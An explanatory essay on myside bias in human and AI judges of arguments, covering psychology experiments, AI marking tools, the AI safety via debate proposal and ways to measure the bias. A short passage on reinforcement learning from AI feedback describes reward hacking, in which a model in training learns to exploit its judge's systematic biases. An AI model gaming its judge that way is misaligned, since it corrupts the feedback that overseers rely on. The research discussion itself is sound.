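# Myside bias in human and AI judges of arguments

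## Myside bias and the proposal to let AI judge arguments

Myside bias is the tendency to judge arguments more favourably when they support what one already believes. For example, an opponent and a supporter of the death penalty each score the same two short arguments for strength. One argument is that courts will sometimes sentence innocent people to death, so the penalty should be abolished. The other is that an executed criminal can never commit another crime, so the penalty should stay. The opponent scores the first argument higher, and the supporter scores the second higher. In *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, Edwards and Smith (1996) used a similar pair, which they wrote to be moderately strong, in an experiment with students.

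Both readers were trying to score argument quality, meaning how well the reasons and evidence support the conclusion, regardless of whether the conclusion is true or the reader agrees with it. Neither made an obvious mistake, but their rankings contradict each other, and the most likely explanation is their prior beliefs about the death penalty.

Schools, testing companies and AI developers have begun using machines to judge arguments, which has made the problem practical. Some of these machines are language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model learns from text that people wrote, and its developers then train it to prefer some answers over others. Either step could bias it. It can still look more neutral than a person because it belongs to no party and gains nothing from either verdict. Human judges are biased too, so finding bias in a model isn't enough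 to decide whether it should replace them. Anyone making that choice needs to know whose bias is larger and which side each one favors.

### Neighbouring ideas

Psychologists have many names for this tendency. Baccini, Christoff and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of the Small Crowd*, list confirmation bias, biased assimilation and attitude congruence bias among them, and worry that the variety hides a common subject. They use "myside bias" broadly, to cover how people produce arguments, search for information and evaluate arguments. Stanovich, West and Toplak (2013), in *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence*, define it about as broadly. A columnist who can think of six reasons for her own view and one against it shows the bias in producing arguments, and a voter who reads only newspapers he agrees with shows it in searching. A judge's official job is only to evaluate arguments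 that someone else has found and written down, so the narrow sense of the term, bias in evaluation, is what matters for judges. In practice the activities overlap, because a judge who searches for objections only when an argument is unwelcome will give lopsided scores.

Belief bias is a related effect from the study of formal logic. Experimenters give people a syllogism and ask whether the conclusion follows from the premises. "All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers" is invalid, because the premises allow roses to be something else that needs water. People tend to accept it anyway, since the conclusion is true. They more easily reject "all insects need oxygen; mice need oxygen; so mice are insects", which has the same form and the same flaw. The question of whether a syllogism is valid has a correct answer, whereas readers of an argument about the death penalty have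 to judge how much the reasons support a conclusion that nobody expects to follow with certainty. Edwards and Smith separate the two effects for another reason as well. Most theories attribute belief bias to a shortcut that people use when the logic gets too hard, and an argument with one premise and one conclusion is not that hard to follow.

Motivated reasoning comes from wanting a conclusion to be true. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) distinguishes the wish to be accurate, which leads people to the ways of thinking they consider most appropriate, from the wish to reach a particular conclusion, which leads them to the ways most likely to yield it. In politics, people usually want their beliefs to be true, but a patient may believe her illness is serious and hope that it is not. Motivated reasoning would make her too lenient toward an argument that the illness is not serious,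 while myside bias would make her too lenient toward an argument that it is.

On this definition, myside bias is a pattern in the scores, regardless of motive. Edwards and Smith leave motive out of their model of the bias and treat its role as an open question. This is convenient for studying AI judges, because researchers can look for the same pattern in an AI's scores without first deciding whether it has motives.

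### AI judges and their uses

An AI judge is a language model used to score arguments or to decide which side of a debate is right or argued better. A user writes a prompt containing the question, the texts and instructions, often with a marking scheme, and the model returns a score or a verdict.

Most people are likely to first encounter AI judges of arguments in marking. Singapore's education ministry has an AI tool, Markly, that helps teachers mark geography essays, and schools are piloting it for history and social studies (Tushara, 2026, *New AI tool helps teachers mark geography essays*). In these subjects, a pupil may have to argue for a position that the marker dislikes. Universities are also looking for ways to reduce the pressure on their markers (Times Higher Education, 2026, *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans*). In *The black box of AI assessment*, Christodoulou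 and Wheadon (2026) describe the first year in which their company, No More Marking, used AI judges to assess pupils' writing. The company uses comparative judgement, in which a judge sees two pieces of work and picks the better one.

Machine marking is older than chatbots, and not all of it uses an AI judge of this kind. In New Jersey, an automated engine alone scored about 90 percent of the essays on one year's state tests, according to GovTech's *New Jersey to Use AI to Score Standardized Writing Tests* (2026). Officials say the engine for the new tests is not generative AI. The testing company trains it on scores that human markers gave to practice tests, and sends unusual or borderline answers to a person. Such an engine is built to reproduce the marks of particular people, so it presumably reproduces their leanings too. A general-purpose language model applies the standards it picked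 up in training, so its bias may not resemble that of the markers it replaces.

Researchers use AI judges too, sometimes on openly political material. *Poli-Bias* (2026) examines how language models treat different countries in international conflicts, and uses another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, as the judge. The judge reads pairs of answers, one for each of two countries, and scores the difference in treatment from 0 to 3 on five kinds of bias. Refusing to answer about only one country counts as unequal treatment, but refusing to answer about both does not. To check whether the judge itself favoured some countries, the researchers had a model from a different developer score everything again, hid the countries' identities, and asked two people to assess 50 of the pairs without seeing the judges' scores.

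An AI judge has the most influence when its verdicts train other models. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, one model writes answers, a second judges them, and the verdicts serve as the reward for training the first. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, ask their judge for eight verdicts on each answer. If six favour the answer, the reward is 0.75. They have a weaker model judge a stronger one because they expect developers to use an older generation of models to oversee the training of the next.

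They study the danger of reward hacking, in which the model in training learns to exploit its judge's systematic errors. Their questions are mathematical rather than political, but a bias towards one side's arguments is also a systematic error. On a political question, a judge with that bias would reward the model for arguing the favoured side regardless of the merits, and the model would learn the bias.

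### AI safety via debate

Much of the research on AI judges of arguments goes back to a proposal by Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) in *AI safety via debate*. They worried that AI systems would come to give answers too complicated for people to check, so they designed a zero-sum game called debate. Two AI systems each state an answer to a question, then take turns making short statements. A judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information.

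Suppose two AI systems debate where someone should go on holiday, the first arguing for Alaska and the second for Bali. Bali is ahead because it sounds warmer, until the first system points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge could not have fully compared the two destinations, but can follow this one line of argument to its end. The scheme rests on the paper's central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, systems that train by playing against each other should learn that honesty wins.

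In a mathematical version of debate, the judge is a simple algorithm and both debaters play perfectly. Such a judge can settle far harder problems by hearing a debate than by checking a single proposed answer (in complexity theory, PSPACE instead of NP). Unlike the algorithm, human judges have prior opinions on subjects such as the death penalty. Irving and colleagues ask what happens when one debater opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes. A debate follows only one line of argument, and the honest reply may depend on premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not. They call this problem belief bias, the logicians' term, but myside bias is the closer description because a debate judge mostly weighs informal arguments. They also concede that someone could trust debate to tell a cat from a dog in a photograph and still doubt that it would persuade people to give up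 mistaken moral views.

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, describe debate as an amplifier. A judge who gives up her biases when a debater exposes them could reach verdicts less biased than her first opinion. But a judge who welcomes whatever confirms her view would encourage debaters to supply more confirmation, and the best strategy might then be a convincing falsehood. Irving and Askell suspect that debate helps above some threshold of judging ability and fails below it. They offer this only as an intuition, and think it unclear which side of the threshold people are on.

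Human time is expensive, so the 2018 proposal was to train a model to predict the human judge's verdicts and let it judge most of the debates. Researchers could test the model by showing it and the human the same debate and comparing their verdicts. The model succeeds when it agrees with the human, even if the human's verdict is biased.

Later experiments often skip the imitation and use an existing language model as the judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, define the judge as either a human or a model weaker than the debaters. They compare debate with consultancy, the usual alternative, in which a single AI system argues for an assigned answer and the judge can question it before deciding. A consultant has no opponent to point out its weak arguments, so only the judge can raise doubts.

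### Why contested questions are the hard case

When a question has a known answer, a judge's bias shows up in its errors. Suppose two parties are right equally often, but the judge wrongly sides with one in thirty debates and with the other in five. Anyone who knows the correct answers can see that the judge favors the first party. This check isn't possible for a question of values, such as whether the state should execute murderers. Some politically heated questions are factual, such as whether the death penalty deters murder, though the answer may be hard to establish. Many disputes involve both kinds of question, so the judge has to weigh values along with evidence.

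Part of the difficulty comes from the purpose of debate. Irving and Askell observe that it is meant for problems with no other source of truth, since developers who had such a source could train on it directly. Without one, nobody can measure whether the debate reached the right answer, so experimenters have mostly chosen questions with verifiable answers. The drawback, as Carro and colleagues explain, is that people hold stronger prior beliefs on polarised political topics, which often lack an objective answer. Their own experiments use little-known scientific and technological developments instead, which makes accuracy measurable but the results less informative about judges who start with firm convictions.

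*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) used subjective questions with an AI judge. Its design cannot measure the judge's accuracy, and it leaves open how much a judge's own beliefs affect its comparison of two arguments, even when it is told to assess particular qualities.

Researchers can detect a bias without knowing the right answer. Irving and Askell cite an experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent around 5,000 résumés in response to real job advertisements, randomly varying whether the name sounded white or African American. Nobody could say which applicants deserved a call back, but most people would agree that the name should not decide it. The equivalent test for a judge of debates uses matched arguments, which support opposite conclusions and are as equal in quality as possible. If a judge still scores its own side higher, the difference is its own-side gap. The analogy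 is imperfect because a name tells an employer nothing about the applicant's ability, whereas a reader with good grounds for rejecting a conclusion may have some reason to distrust an argument for it. Whoever decides that two arguments are equally good also has opinions, which may bias that decision.

### Biased compared with whom?

The human baseline is the size and direction of bias in the human judges that an AI judge would replace. Those judges depend on the job. They would be trained markers working to a common standard in a state test, and the pupil's own teacher in a classroom. For debate, the choice of human judges is still open. Irving and Askell consider people picked at random, people selected or trained for good judgement, and teams. A panel with equal numbers from each side of a dispute sets a higher standard for the AI than a single lay reader does, because opposite biases can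 cancel. Expertise alone does not eliminate the bias. *The Elusive Search for Individual Differences in Myside Thinking* (2022) describes myside bias as present in every demographic group and in expert reasoners.

A model's own side is also less clear. The natural approach is to ask the model the question before it sees any arguments and treat its answer as its prior belief, but *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* notes that researchers have not agreed on how best to measure such beliefs.

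Whether human graders or an AI model are more biased can depend on how bias is measured. Suppose half the graders in a pool are on the left and half on the right, and each adds half a point to essays they agree with. Every grader has an own-side gap, but across many essays the pool has no lean, meaning no constant tilt towards one political side. If only one grader marks each essay, a pupil's mark still depends on which grader they get. If the pool were replaced by one model that added a fifth of a point to every left-wing essay, the model's bias would be smaller than any grader's, but it would always favour the same side, and no other grader would offset it.

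The model might also look better on a routine quality check. Christodoulou and Wheadon distinguish reliability (getting the same result each time) from validity (measuring what the test is supposed to measure). A judge that favours the same side every time can be perfectly reliable. A school might reasonably prefer the model if it cares most about the fairness of each mark, or keep its human graders if it cares most about treating the two political sides alike.

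## How the bias is measured and when it is a mistake

### A simple model of a rating

Before a school can compare its graders with an AI model, it has to express both biases in the same terms. A simple equation does most of the work, and psychologists fit more elaborate versions of it to their data:

rating = constant + q × quality + m × agreement + error

Let quality be 1 for a good argument and 0 for a poor one, and let agreement be 1 when an argument supports the judge's own side and 0 when it supports the other. Then q is the number of points the judge gives for good reasoning, and m, the own-side gap, is the number the judge gives an argument for being on their side. The constant reflects how generous the judge is in general, and the error term covers everything else, such as tiredness or a dislike of the writer's style.

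The ratio m/q compares the weight a judge gives to agreement (m) with the weight they give to quality (q). If it is above 1, the judge scores a poor argument for their own side higher than a good argument for the other side. The ratio also helps compare judges who use the scale differently. An AI judge that gives nearly every essay 6, 7 or 8 out of 10 will have a small m, but its q will be small too, so it may be no fairer than a human who uses the whole scale.

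One weakness of the ratio is that q depends on how bad the experimenter made the poor arguments. In *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority* (Deans-Browne, Băitanu et al., 2024), 152 Americans rated short political arguments on a six-point scale. Arguments scored about 1.95 points higher when raters fully embraced the claim than when they fully rejected it. Good arguments scored 1.45 points higher than arguments that relied on the word of an authority, which gives a ratio of about 1.3. They scored only 0.79 points higher than arguments that included evidence against their own conclusion, which gives a ratio of about 2.5, even though the raters and their bias were the same. Comparing a human's ratio with an AI's therefore means little unless both rated the same arguments.

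Matching the arguments on both sides for quality rules out the possibility that a judge scores one side higher because its arguments are better. For example, an economist may favour a carbon tax because she has read the best arguments on both sides and found those for the tax stronger. If she then scores the arguments for it higher, she may be right. Without matching, quality and agreement go together in her scores, and the equation can't separate their effects.

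Researchers can measure the own-side gap with a pool of human judges even when the two arguments differ in quality. Suppose the argument against the tax is better by 0.3 points, and every judge adds 1.2 points to their own side. Supporters of the tax will prefer their own argument by 0.9 points, and opponents will prefer theirs by 1.5. The average of the two is 1.2, which is the own-side gap, because the difference in quality lowers one group's preference and raises the other's by the same amount. A single AI model usually has only one opinion on a topic, so this method isn't available, and any difference in quality between the arguments distorts the estimate of its bias.

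### Scoring arguments and telling them apart

A judge who gives extra points to arguments for her own side may still be skilled at telling good arguments from bad ones. Some psychologists study this ability, called discrimination, with signal detection theory. In this theory, each argument gives the judge an impression of its strength, and she accepts the argument if the impression passes a threshold. Good arguments make a stronger impression on average, but impressions vary, so some bad arguments seem stronger than some good ones. Discrimination is the distance between the average impressions of good and bad arguments, relative to how much the impressions vary.

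Suppose a judge's impressions average 0 for bad arguments and 1 for good ones, with a standard deviation of 1 for each. When the conclusion is unwelcome, she sets her threshold for accepting an argument at 0.5. She then accepts 69 percent of the good arguments and 31 percent of the bad ones, a difference of 38 percentage points. When the conclusion is welcome, she lowers the threshold to −1 and accepts 98 percent of the good arguments and 84 percent of the bad ones, a difference of 14 points. Her ability to tell good arguments from bad ones is the same in both cases, and she is only more lenient when she likes the conclusion. Anyone who compares the percentages will wrongly conclude that she reasons worse about conclusions she likes.

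Psychologists may have misunderstood for decades how belief affects reasoning about syllogisms. Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018) explain in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* that nearly every theory of belief bias predicts that people are better at telling valid from invalid reasoning when the conclusion is unbelievable. They used signal detection to reanalyse 22 studies with 993 participants and found that believability did not generally affect this ability, though it seemed to for some people, depending on how well they reasoned.

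Everyday political arguments are harder to analyse because nobody can prove that one is valid. In *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning*, a 2023 conference paper, Deans-Browne and Singmann reported two analyses of the same ratings. The first used a linear model like the equation above, with an extra term to test whether belief changed the effect of quality, and they found no evidence that it did. For the second, they divided the ratings into high and low and applied signal detection. People were better at telling good arguments from bad ones when they believed the claim more strongly, which was not the direction the researchers expected. They suspect that the results differ because the linear model assumes a straight-line relationship between belief and ratings. Both analyses start from the finding that people favour arguments they agree with, so the own-side gap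 is not in doubt. But any claim that a judge, human or AI, reasons worse about one side should hold up under both methods.

If a judge adds the same number of points to every argument on one side, someone who knows the number can subtract it. But if the judge can't tell that side's good arguments from its bad ones, correcting the scores won't recover the difference.

Signal detection also leaves some room for disagreement about why belief affects people's judgements. Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2019) describe two rival explanations of belief bias. People may set a more lenient threshold for believable conclusions, or believable arguments may seem stronger to them. Lowering the threshold by one unit leads to the same decisions as raising the impression of strength by one unit, so ordinary yes-or-no judgements can't show which explanation is right.

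In a forced choice, a judge must pick one of two arguments, so she can't be lenient to both. *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (2014) describes experiments in which people had to say which of two syllogisms was valid. The first two experiments found no belief bias. Debate is also a forced choice, but the two debaters argue for opposite conclusions, so a judge who is lenient only to arguments she agrees with will still favour her own side.

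### The own-side gap and the lean of a pool

If every judge in a pool has the same own-side gap, the lean of the pool is easy to calculate:

lean = own-side gap × (share of judges on one side − share on the other)

The lean is zero in an evenly split pool. If two thirds of the judges favour one side and each has an own-side gap of 1.2 points, the pool leans towards that side by 0.4 points. A single AI model that adds 0.4 points to that side has the same lean, though its bias on each verdict is a third as large as each judge's.

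The model also makes appeals less useful. A debater who loses before one human judge can ask for another, who may have the opposite bias. When everyone uses the same model, a second opinion is likely to repeat the first one's bias.

We can't tell an own-side gap from a political lean in a single model using only one pair of arguments. If the model scores an argument for abortion rights higher than a matched argument against them, it may be following its own opinion on abortion, or it may favour left-wing conclusions whatever its opinion.

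Varying the topic helps distinguish myside bias from a political lean, but only if the model's opinions don't all fall on the same political side. If they do, both would produce the same scores. A model might support abortion rights and also support nuclear power, which in many countries is more popular on the right. If it favours the arguments for both, it is probably following its opinions. If it favours the left-wing argument each time, it probably has a political lean.

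Experimenters can match arguments more easily by swapping their conclusions. For example, a report could compare murder rates in ten pairs of neighbouring states, one with the death penalty and one without. Half the copies would show lower rates in the states with the death penalty, and half would show higher rates. The method is identical, so a judge who finds it sound in one version and flawed in the other is reacting to the result. Arguments about values are harder to reverse. The argument that courts may execute innocent people, for instance, has no obvious counterpart that supports the death penalty.

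The experimenter can also ask for the model's opinion first and check whether its later scores follow that opinion across many topics. Asking in a separate conversation is safer, because a model that has just stated an opinion will read it along with the arguments and may adjust its scores to be consistent with it. People may do the same, but Deans-Browne and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment of this type, the effect of belief was similar whether participants gave their opinions before or after rating the arguments. The Martingale Score, a measure of bias in models, also starts from a stated opinion, and tests how well it predicts the direction in which that opinion later changes.

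### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Two debaters, Pro and Con, argue about a policy, and Con's argument is better by 0.3 points. Half the human judges support the policy and half oppose it, and each adds 1.2 points to their own side. The AI judge always adds 0.4 points to Pro. For simplicity, there is no random error. The last column shows the same debate, but with Con's argument better by 0.6 points.

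| Judge | Con better by 0.3 | Con better by 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge | Pro by 0.1 (wrong) | Con by 0.2 (right) |
| Human who supports the policy | Pro by 0.9 (wrong) | Pro by 0.6 (wrong) |
| Human who opposes the policy | Con by 1.5 (right) | Con by 1.8 (right) |
| Average score of the evenly split pool | Con by 0.3 (right) | Con by 0.6 (right) |

In the first debate, the AI judge wrongly picks Pro every time, while a human drawn at random from the pool is right half the time, despite having three times the bias. In the second debate, the AI judge is always right, and a randomly drawn human is still right only half the time. Each judge's bias is the same in both debates. The AI judge errs only when Con is better by less than 0.4 points, while a human errs whenever the side they disagree with is better by less than 1.2 points.

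Over many debates, a judge with a smaller bias usually makes fewer mistakes. Suppose the better side is equally often Pro and Con, and its advantage is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2 points. The AI judge would then get 10 percent of the debates wrong, and a lone human would get 30 percent wrong. But all of the AI judge's mistakes would go against Con, while the human mistakes would fall equally on both sides.

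The pool's average score is right in both debates because the opposite biases cancel. If the judges vote instead, half vote for Pro and half for Con, and the pool ties in both debates. When the arguments are close in quality, the biases also have to balance exactly, or nearly so. The average score of three judges drawn at random from the pool would be right half the time in the first debate and seven times out of eight in the second. Real judges also make random errors, which would make the results less all-or-nothing than those in the table.

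### When a biased rating can be rational

The example assumes that adding points to one's own side is a mistake, but some psychologists who study the effect are reluctant to assume this. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues point out in *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments Cannot Explain Belief-Driven Argument Evaluation* (2025) that an effect of prior beliefs on ratings is not necessarily irrational. The argument for this view is based on Bayes' rule, which gives the rational way to revise a belief given new evidence.

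Hahn (2020) argues in *Argument Quality in Real World Argumentation* that an argument's strength depends on its diagnosticity, or how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Her example is the argument that a drug is safe because no trial has found side effects. If nobody has run any trials, the argument is worthless, since there would be no reports of side effects either way. After fifty careful trials, it is strong, because they would probably have caught an unsafe drug. The argument's form and conclusion are the same in both cases, and only its diagnosticity differs.

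Baccini and Hartmann (2022), in *The Myside Bias in Argument Evaluation*, build a model of the bias on this idea. They aim to reproduce three experimental findings: people overrate arguments for what they believe and underrate arguments against it, people with no opinion show no such bias, and people with firmer beliefs show more of it.

Their model starts with an unbiased judge. Let b be the judge's prior belief in a claim, as a probability. Let x be the chance of meeting the evidence if the claim is false, divided by the chance of meeting it if the claim is true. Hahn's ratio is the other way up, so here a smaller x means a stronger argument for the claim. An x of 1 means the argument is irrelevant, and anything above 1 counts against the claim. After hearing the argument, the unbiased judge's belief becomes

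b / (b + x(1 − b))

The biased judge uses the same rule but replaces x with a perceived value, x′:

x′ = 2x(1 − b)^γ / (b^γ + (1 − b)^γ)

The constant γ lies between 0 and 1, and a larger γ makes the bias stronger. Suppose γ is 0.5 and an argument has an x of 0.5, which means that the evidence is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. A neutral judge, with b at 0.5, perceives the argument correctly and moves from 50 to 67 percent. A judge who starts at 80 percent perceives an x of 0.33, as if the evidence were three times as likely, and moves too far, to 92 percent instead of 89. A judge who starts at 20 percent perceives an x of 0.67 and moves too little, to 27 percent instead of 33.

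In the model, the order of the arguments also matters. Suppose a neutral judge hears two equally strong arguments, one for the claim and one against. An unbiased judge would end at 50 percent in either order. With γ at 0.5, the biased judge ends at 55 percent if the supporting argument comes first and at 46 percent if it comes second. The first argument creates a slight opinion, which then biases the judge against the second. A debate judge like this would favour whoever spoke first, even if she began with no opinion. Experimenters can check for this by running each debate in both orders.

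So far the formula only describes the bias. To justify it, Baccini and Hartmann suggest that the argument also prompts the judge to consider whether the claim fits her other beliefs. If it does, the fit is a second piece of evidence, which a rational judge should use. They assume that if she already knew whether the claim was true, learning that it fits her other beliefs would tell her nothing more about the argument. By Bayes' rule, she can then multiply x by a similar ratio for the fit, which is the chance that the claim would fit her beliefs if it were false, divided by the chance that it would fit if it were true.

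They set the chance that a claim fits the judge's beliefs at (1 − b)^γ if the claim is false and at half the sum of b^γ and (1 − b)^γ if it is true. The product is then exactly x′, which makes the biased judge a rational judge with more evidence. For someone who starts at 80 percent, again with γ at 0.5, the chances are 45 percent if the claim is false and 67 percent if it is true, so it seems reasonable for her to take the fit as support.

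The justification depends on these numbers. For someone who starts at 20 percent, the claim has an 89 percent chance of fitting his other beliefs if it is false and a 67 percent chance if it is true, so finding that it fits should make him doubt it more. This conflicts with the paper's premise that a good fit supports a claim, so the argument works better for supporters than for opponents.

Another problem is that the adjustment depends on the judge's prior belief and ignores the content of the argument. The supporter at 80 percent would move to 86 percent after hearing something irrelevant. She would even treat a weak argument against her view, with an x of 1.2, as support for it. An irrelevant remark seems to give her no new evidence about how well her beliefs fit together, especially if she already considered the fit when she formed her opinion.

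Baccini and Hartmann don't claim to have shown that people reason this way, and they say that experiments still need to test the model. They also acknowledge Mercier and Sperber's rival view that people can recognise a good argument against their own position when someone else presents it. The model is best read as showing that a rational judge could produce the same pattern of scores, so an own-side gap alone doesn't prove irrationality.

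### Surprising claims and their sources

A more familiar defence of the bias is that an unexpected claim can be a reason to trust its source less. If a stranger says that the Earth is flat, most listeners will think less of the stranger and keep their view of the Earth. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, tested this with less extreme claims. Some participants read that one of the best remedies for a severe cough is drinking plenty of fluids, and others read that it is valium. In some versions the speaker was a clinical nurse specialist. Across the experiments, people judged a source less reliable after an unexpected claim, and they gave less weight to claims from less reliable sources.

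Bayes' rule supports this reaction. In a model by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, a reliable source always reports the truth and an unreliable one in effect tosses a coin. Suppose two listeners each give a source a 50 percent chance of being reliable, and it makes a claim that one thinks is 80 percent likely and the other thinks is 20 percent likely. The first listener should then raise the source's chance of being reliable to 62 percent, and the second should lower it to 29 percent. A related model, by Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere, allows for sources that tend to say the opposite of the truth. A listener who suspects a source of this can rationally take its claim as evidence that the claim is false, as a buyer might when a used-car dealer recommends one car over another.

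This matters for debate because a judge often can't check what the debaters say. If a debater cites a study that the judge can't look up, and its result contradicts much of what she knows, she has good reason to wonder whether the study exists or whether the debater has described it fairly. She should be less suspicious of a study with an unsurprising result. A judge who trusted both studies equally would be ignoring relevant information, and a dishonest debater could exploit that by inventing evidence.

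However, when a judge is asked only about the quality of an argument, her prior belief in the conclusion isn't one of the reasons she has to weigh. Hahn notes that some measures of an argument's force factor out the prior belief, which allows comparisons between arguments for claims that are not equally plausible. In a project she describes, analysts examine newspaper opinion pieces as referees rather than as parties to the dispute. Trippas and colleagues write that relying on prior beliefs is often sensible but can do harm when the task is to assess the form of an argument, as in a court of law.

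A judge may also count the same belief twice. When deciding which debater is right, she should combine her prior belief with the strength of the arguments. If she has already marked down the opposing argument because she doubts its conclusion, her prior belief affects the verdict twice, once through the lower mark and once directly. This is why the supporter in the earlier example ended at 92 percent instead of 89, unless she had the extra evidence that Baccini and Hartmann describe. Judges of debates therefore need to know whether they are deciding which answer is right or who argued better, and a comparison between human and AI judges is fair only if both receive the same instruction.

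Even a judge who follows the instruction perfectly may have an own-side gap. To decide how diagnostic a piece of evidence is, she has to estimate how likely that evidence would be if the claim were false, and her estimate depends on her other beliefs. A supporter and an opponent of the death penalty could both set aside their views on executions, as instructed, and still disagree about how often courts convict innocent people. If the opponent thinks it happens more often, she would score the argument from wrongful convictions higher.

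## Laboratory experiments on how people rate arguments

### Two invented studies of the death penalty

*Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) reports one of the best-known experiments on the bias. The experimenters surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and selected 48 with firm and consistent views on the death penalty, half for it and half against it. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it doesn't. One study followed murder rates over time and the other compared neighbouring states. The experimenters varied which method went with which result, so neither side always had the better method.

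The students first saw a study's result, then read about its methods, critics' objections and the researchers' replies. They rated the study on scales from −8 to 8. On how convincing the studies were, supporters of the death penalty gave the one on their side an average of 1.4 and the other −1.8, a difference of 3.2 points. Opponents gave the study on their side 0.1 and the other −2.1, a difference of 2.2. Averaging the two differences cancels out any difference in quality between the studies and gives an own-side gap of 2.7 points.

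Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the experiment online with 118 people, using the same format and questions. Supporters preferred the study on their own side by 4.1 points and opponents by 2.2, for an average of 3.2. The two experiments were more than thirty years apart and had very different participants, so the finding that people's ratings are biased seems solid.

The original experiment is famous for a second finding, that students on each side said their views on the death penalty had become more extreme after reading both studies. This finding has held up less well. All the students had read the same mixed evidence, so there was no comparison group. Guess and Coppock randomly varied how much evidence people read for each side, and found that supporters and opponents both moved in the direction of the evidence. They also report that replications that measured attitudes before and after,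 instead of asking people how much they had changed, found no polarisation. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that mixed evidence pushes some people from a moderate view to an extreme one, but not often. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993), in *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon*, ran four follow-up studies and found that the bias in ratings, which is separate from polarisation, was substantial.

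A reader can therefore give an argument a low score and still move toward its conclusion. In a debate, where the judge has to decide which answer is right, her scores could make her look less open to the other side's evidence than she is.

### Why unwelcome arguments get more scrutiny

Lord and colleagues thought that people accept welcome evidence at face value and look for flaws in the rest. Edwards and Smith developed this idea into a step-by-step model. In their model, reading an argument automatically brings related material to mind, including the reader's own beliefs. If the argument conflicts with those beliefs, the reader searches her memory for objections, and any she finds lower her rating. She doesn't search for objections if the argument fits her beliefs.

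Two other explanations also predict biased ratings. People may remember more material that favours their own side, so that material comes to mind whatever they read. Or, as Kunda proposed, they may always search their memory for support for what they already believe. On either explanation, people should have as many thoughts about an argument they agree with as about one they disagree with. Edwards and Smith's model predicts that they will spend longer reading the one they disagree with and have more thoughts about it, most of them objections.

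They tested these predictions on 54 students at the University of Michigan, who had stated their opinions four to six weeks earlier. The students read 14 arguments, one for and one against a proposal on each of seven issues, including the death penalty, hitting children and adoption by gay and lesbian couples. Each argument had one premise and one conclusion. The students were told to judge how far the conclusion followed from the premise, not whether it was true. On a seven-point scale, the arguments for the proposals averaged 3.53 and those against averaged 3.57, so the two sides were well matched overall.

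On five of the seven issues, students rated arguments against their own view about half as strong as arguments for it. They also spent longer reading the opposing arguments. The students then had three minutes per issue to write their thoughts about one of the conclusions. Those who disagreed with it generally wrote more, mostly objections. Some wrote nearly the same objection twice, although the form asked for different ones. For example, one student who supported gay adoption wrote that gay couples can provide as much care as heterosexual couples, and then that they can provide as much monitoring and money.

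The results fit the model better than they fit its rivals, but they don't prove it. People may read an unwelcome argument slowly because it surprises them. The students also listed their thoughts after rating the arguments, so some of the objections may have been justifications for the scores they had given.

*Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments Cannot Explain Belief-Driven Argument Evaluation* tested another possible mechanism, in which an argument that readers agree with reminds them of other reasons on the same side, and they credit those reasons to the argument itself. If this happens, readers should later be more likely to say they had seen sentences supporting their view, whether or not the text contained them. The researchers had 112 Americans rate eight political arguments and then gave them a surprise memory test. Beliefs affected memory for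 some arguments but not others, and the researchers suspect that people fall back on their beliefs only when the memory task is hard. The bias in ratings was present throughout, so this mechanism can't account for it.

If extra scrutiny is the main cause, debate might reduce the bias, because the opposing debater will point out flaws that a judge doesn't look for in an argument she likes. None of these experiments included an opposing debater.

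### Political claims with good and bad arguments

Later experiments extended the finding to other subjects. Taber and Lodge (2006) used arguments about affirmative action and gun control. Supporters and opponents of each measure both rated the arguments on their own side as stronger (described in Jirschitzka, Kimmerle and Cress, 2016, *A New Method for Re-Analyzing Evaluation Bias*).

Experiments with matched arguments show that people are biased, but to compare that bias with the effect of argument quality, experimenters have to vary quality too. Stanovich and West did this in 1997 with one-sentence arguments from an imaginary conversation, and had eight philosophers rate the same arguments to check their quality. According to Deans-Browne and colleagues, participants' beliefs predicted their ratings better than the quality of the arguments did. Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2013) also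 varied the strength of political arguments, and other researchers later gave their materials to language models.

The most thorough comparison is Deans-Browne and Singmann (2025), *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, which reports three experiments using arguments like those on social media. Participants rated how strongly they believed eight political claims, such as "abortion should be legal in the United States", and rated the quality of one argument about each claim.

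The good arguments gave statistical or causal evidence (Hedrih, 2025, *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*). One was that the US gun homicide rate is 25 times the average of 22 comparable rich countries. The bad arguments restated the claim or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition. Before the first experiment, the researchers had 49 Americans, most of them Democrats, compare the arguments side by side to check that the good ones seemed better.

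In the first experiment, participants rated good arguments higher than bad ones, but their agreement with an argument affected their ratings about three times as much as its quality did.

In the second experiment, half the participants rated the arguments before giving their beliefs, in case asking for beliefs first had implied that they should affect the ratings. The order made no apparent difference, and the results matched those of the first experiment, even though the participants had much less education on average. Edwards and Smith's results also suggest that being asked for an opinion just beforehand doesn't explain the bias, since their students had given their opinions weeks earlier.

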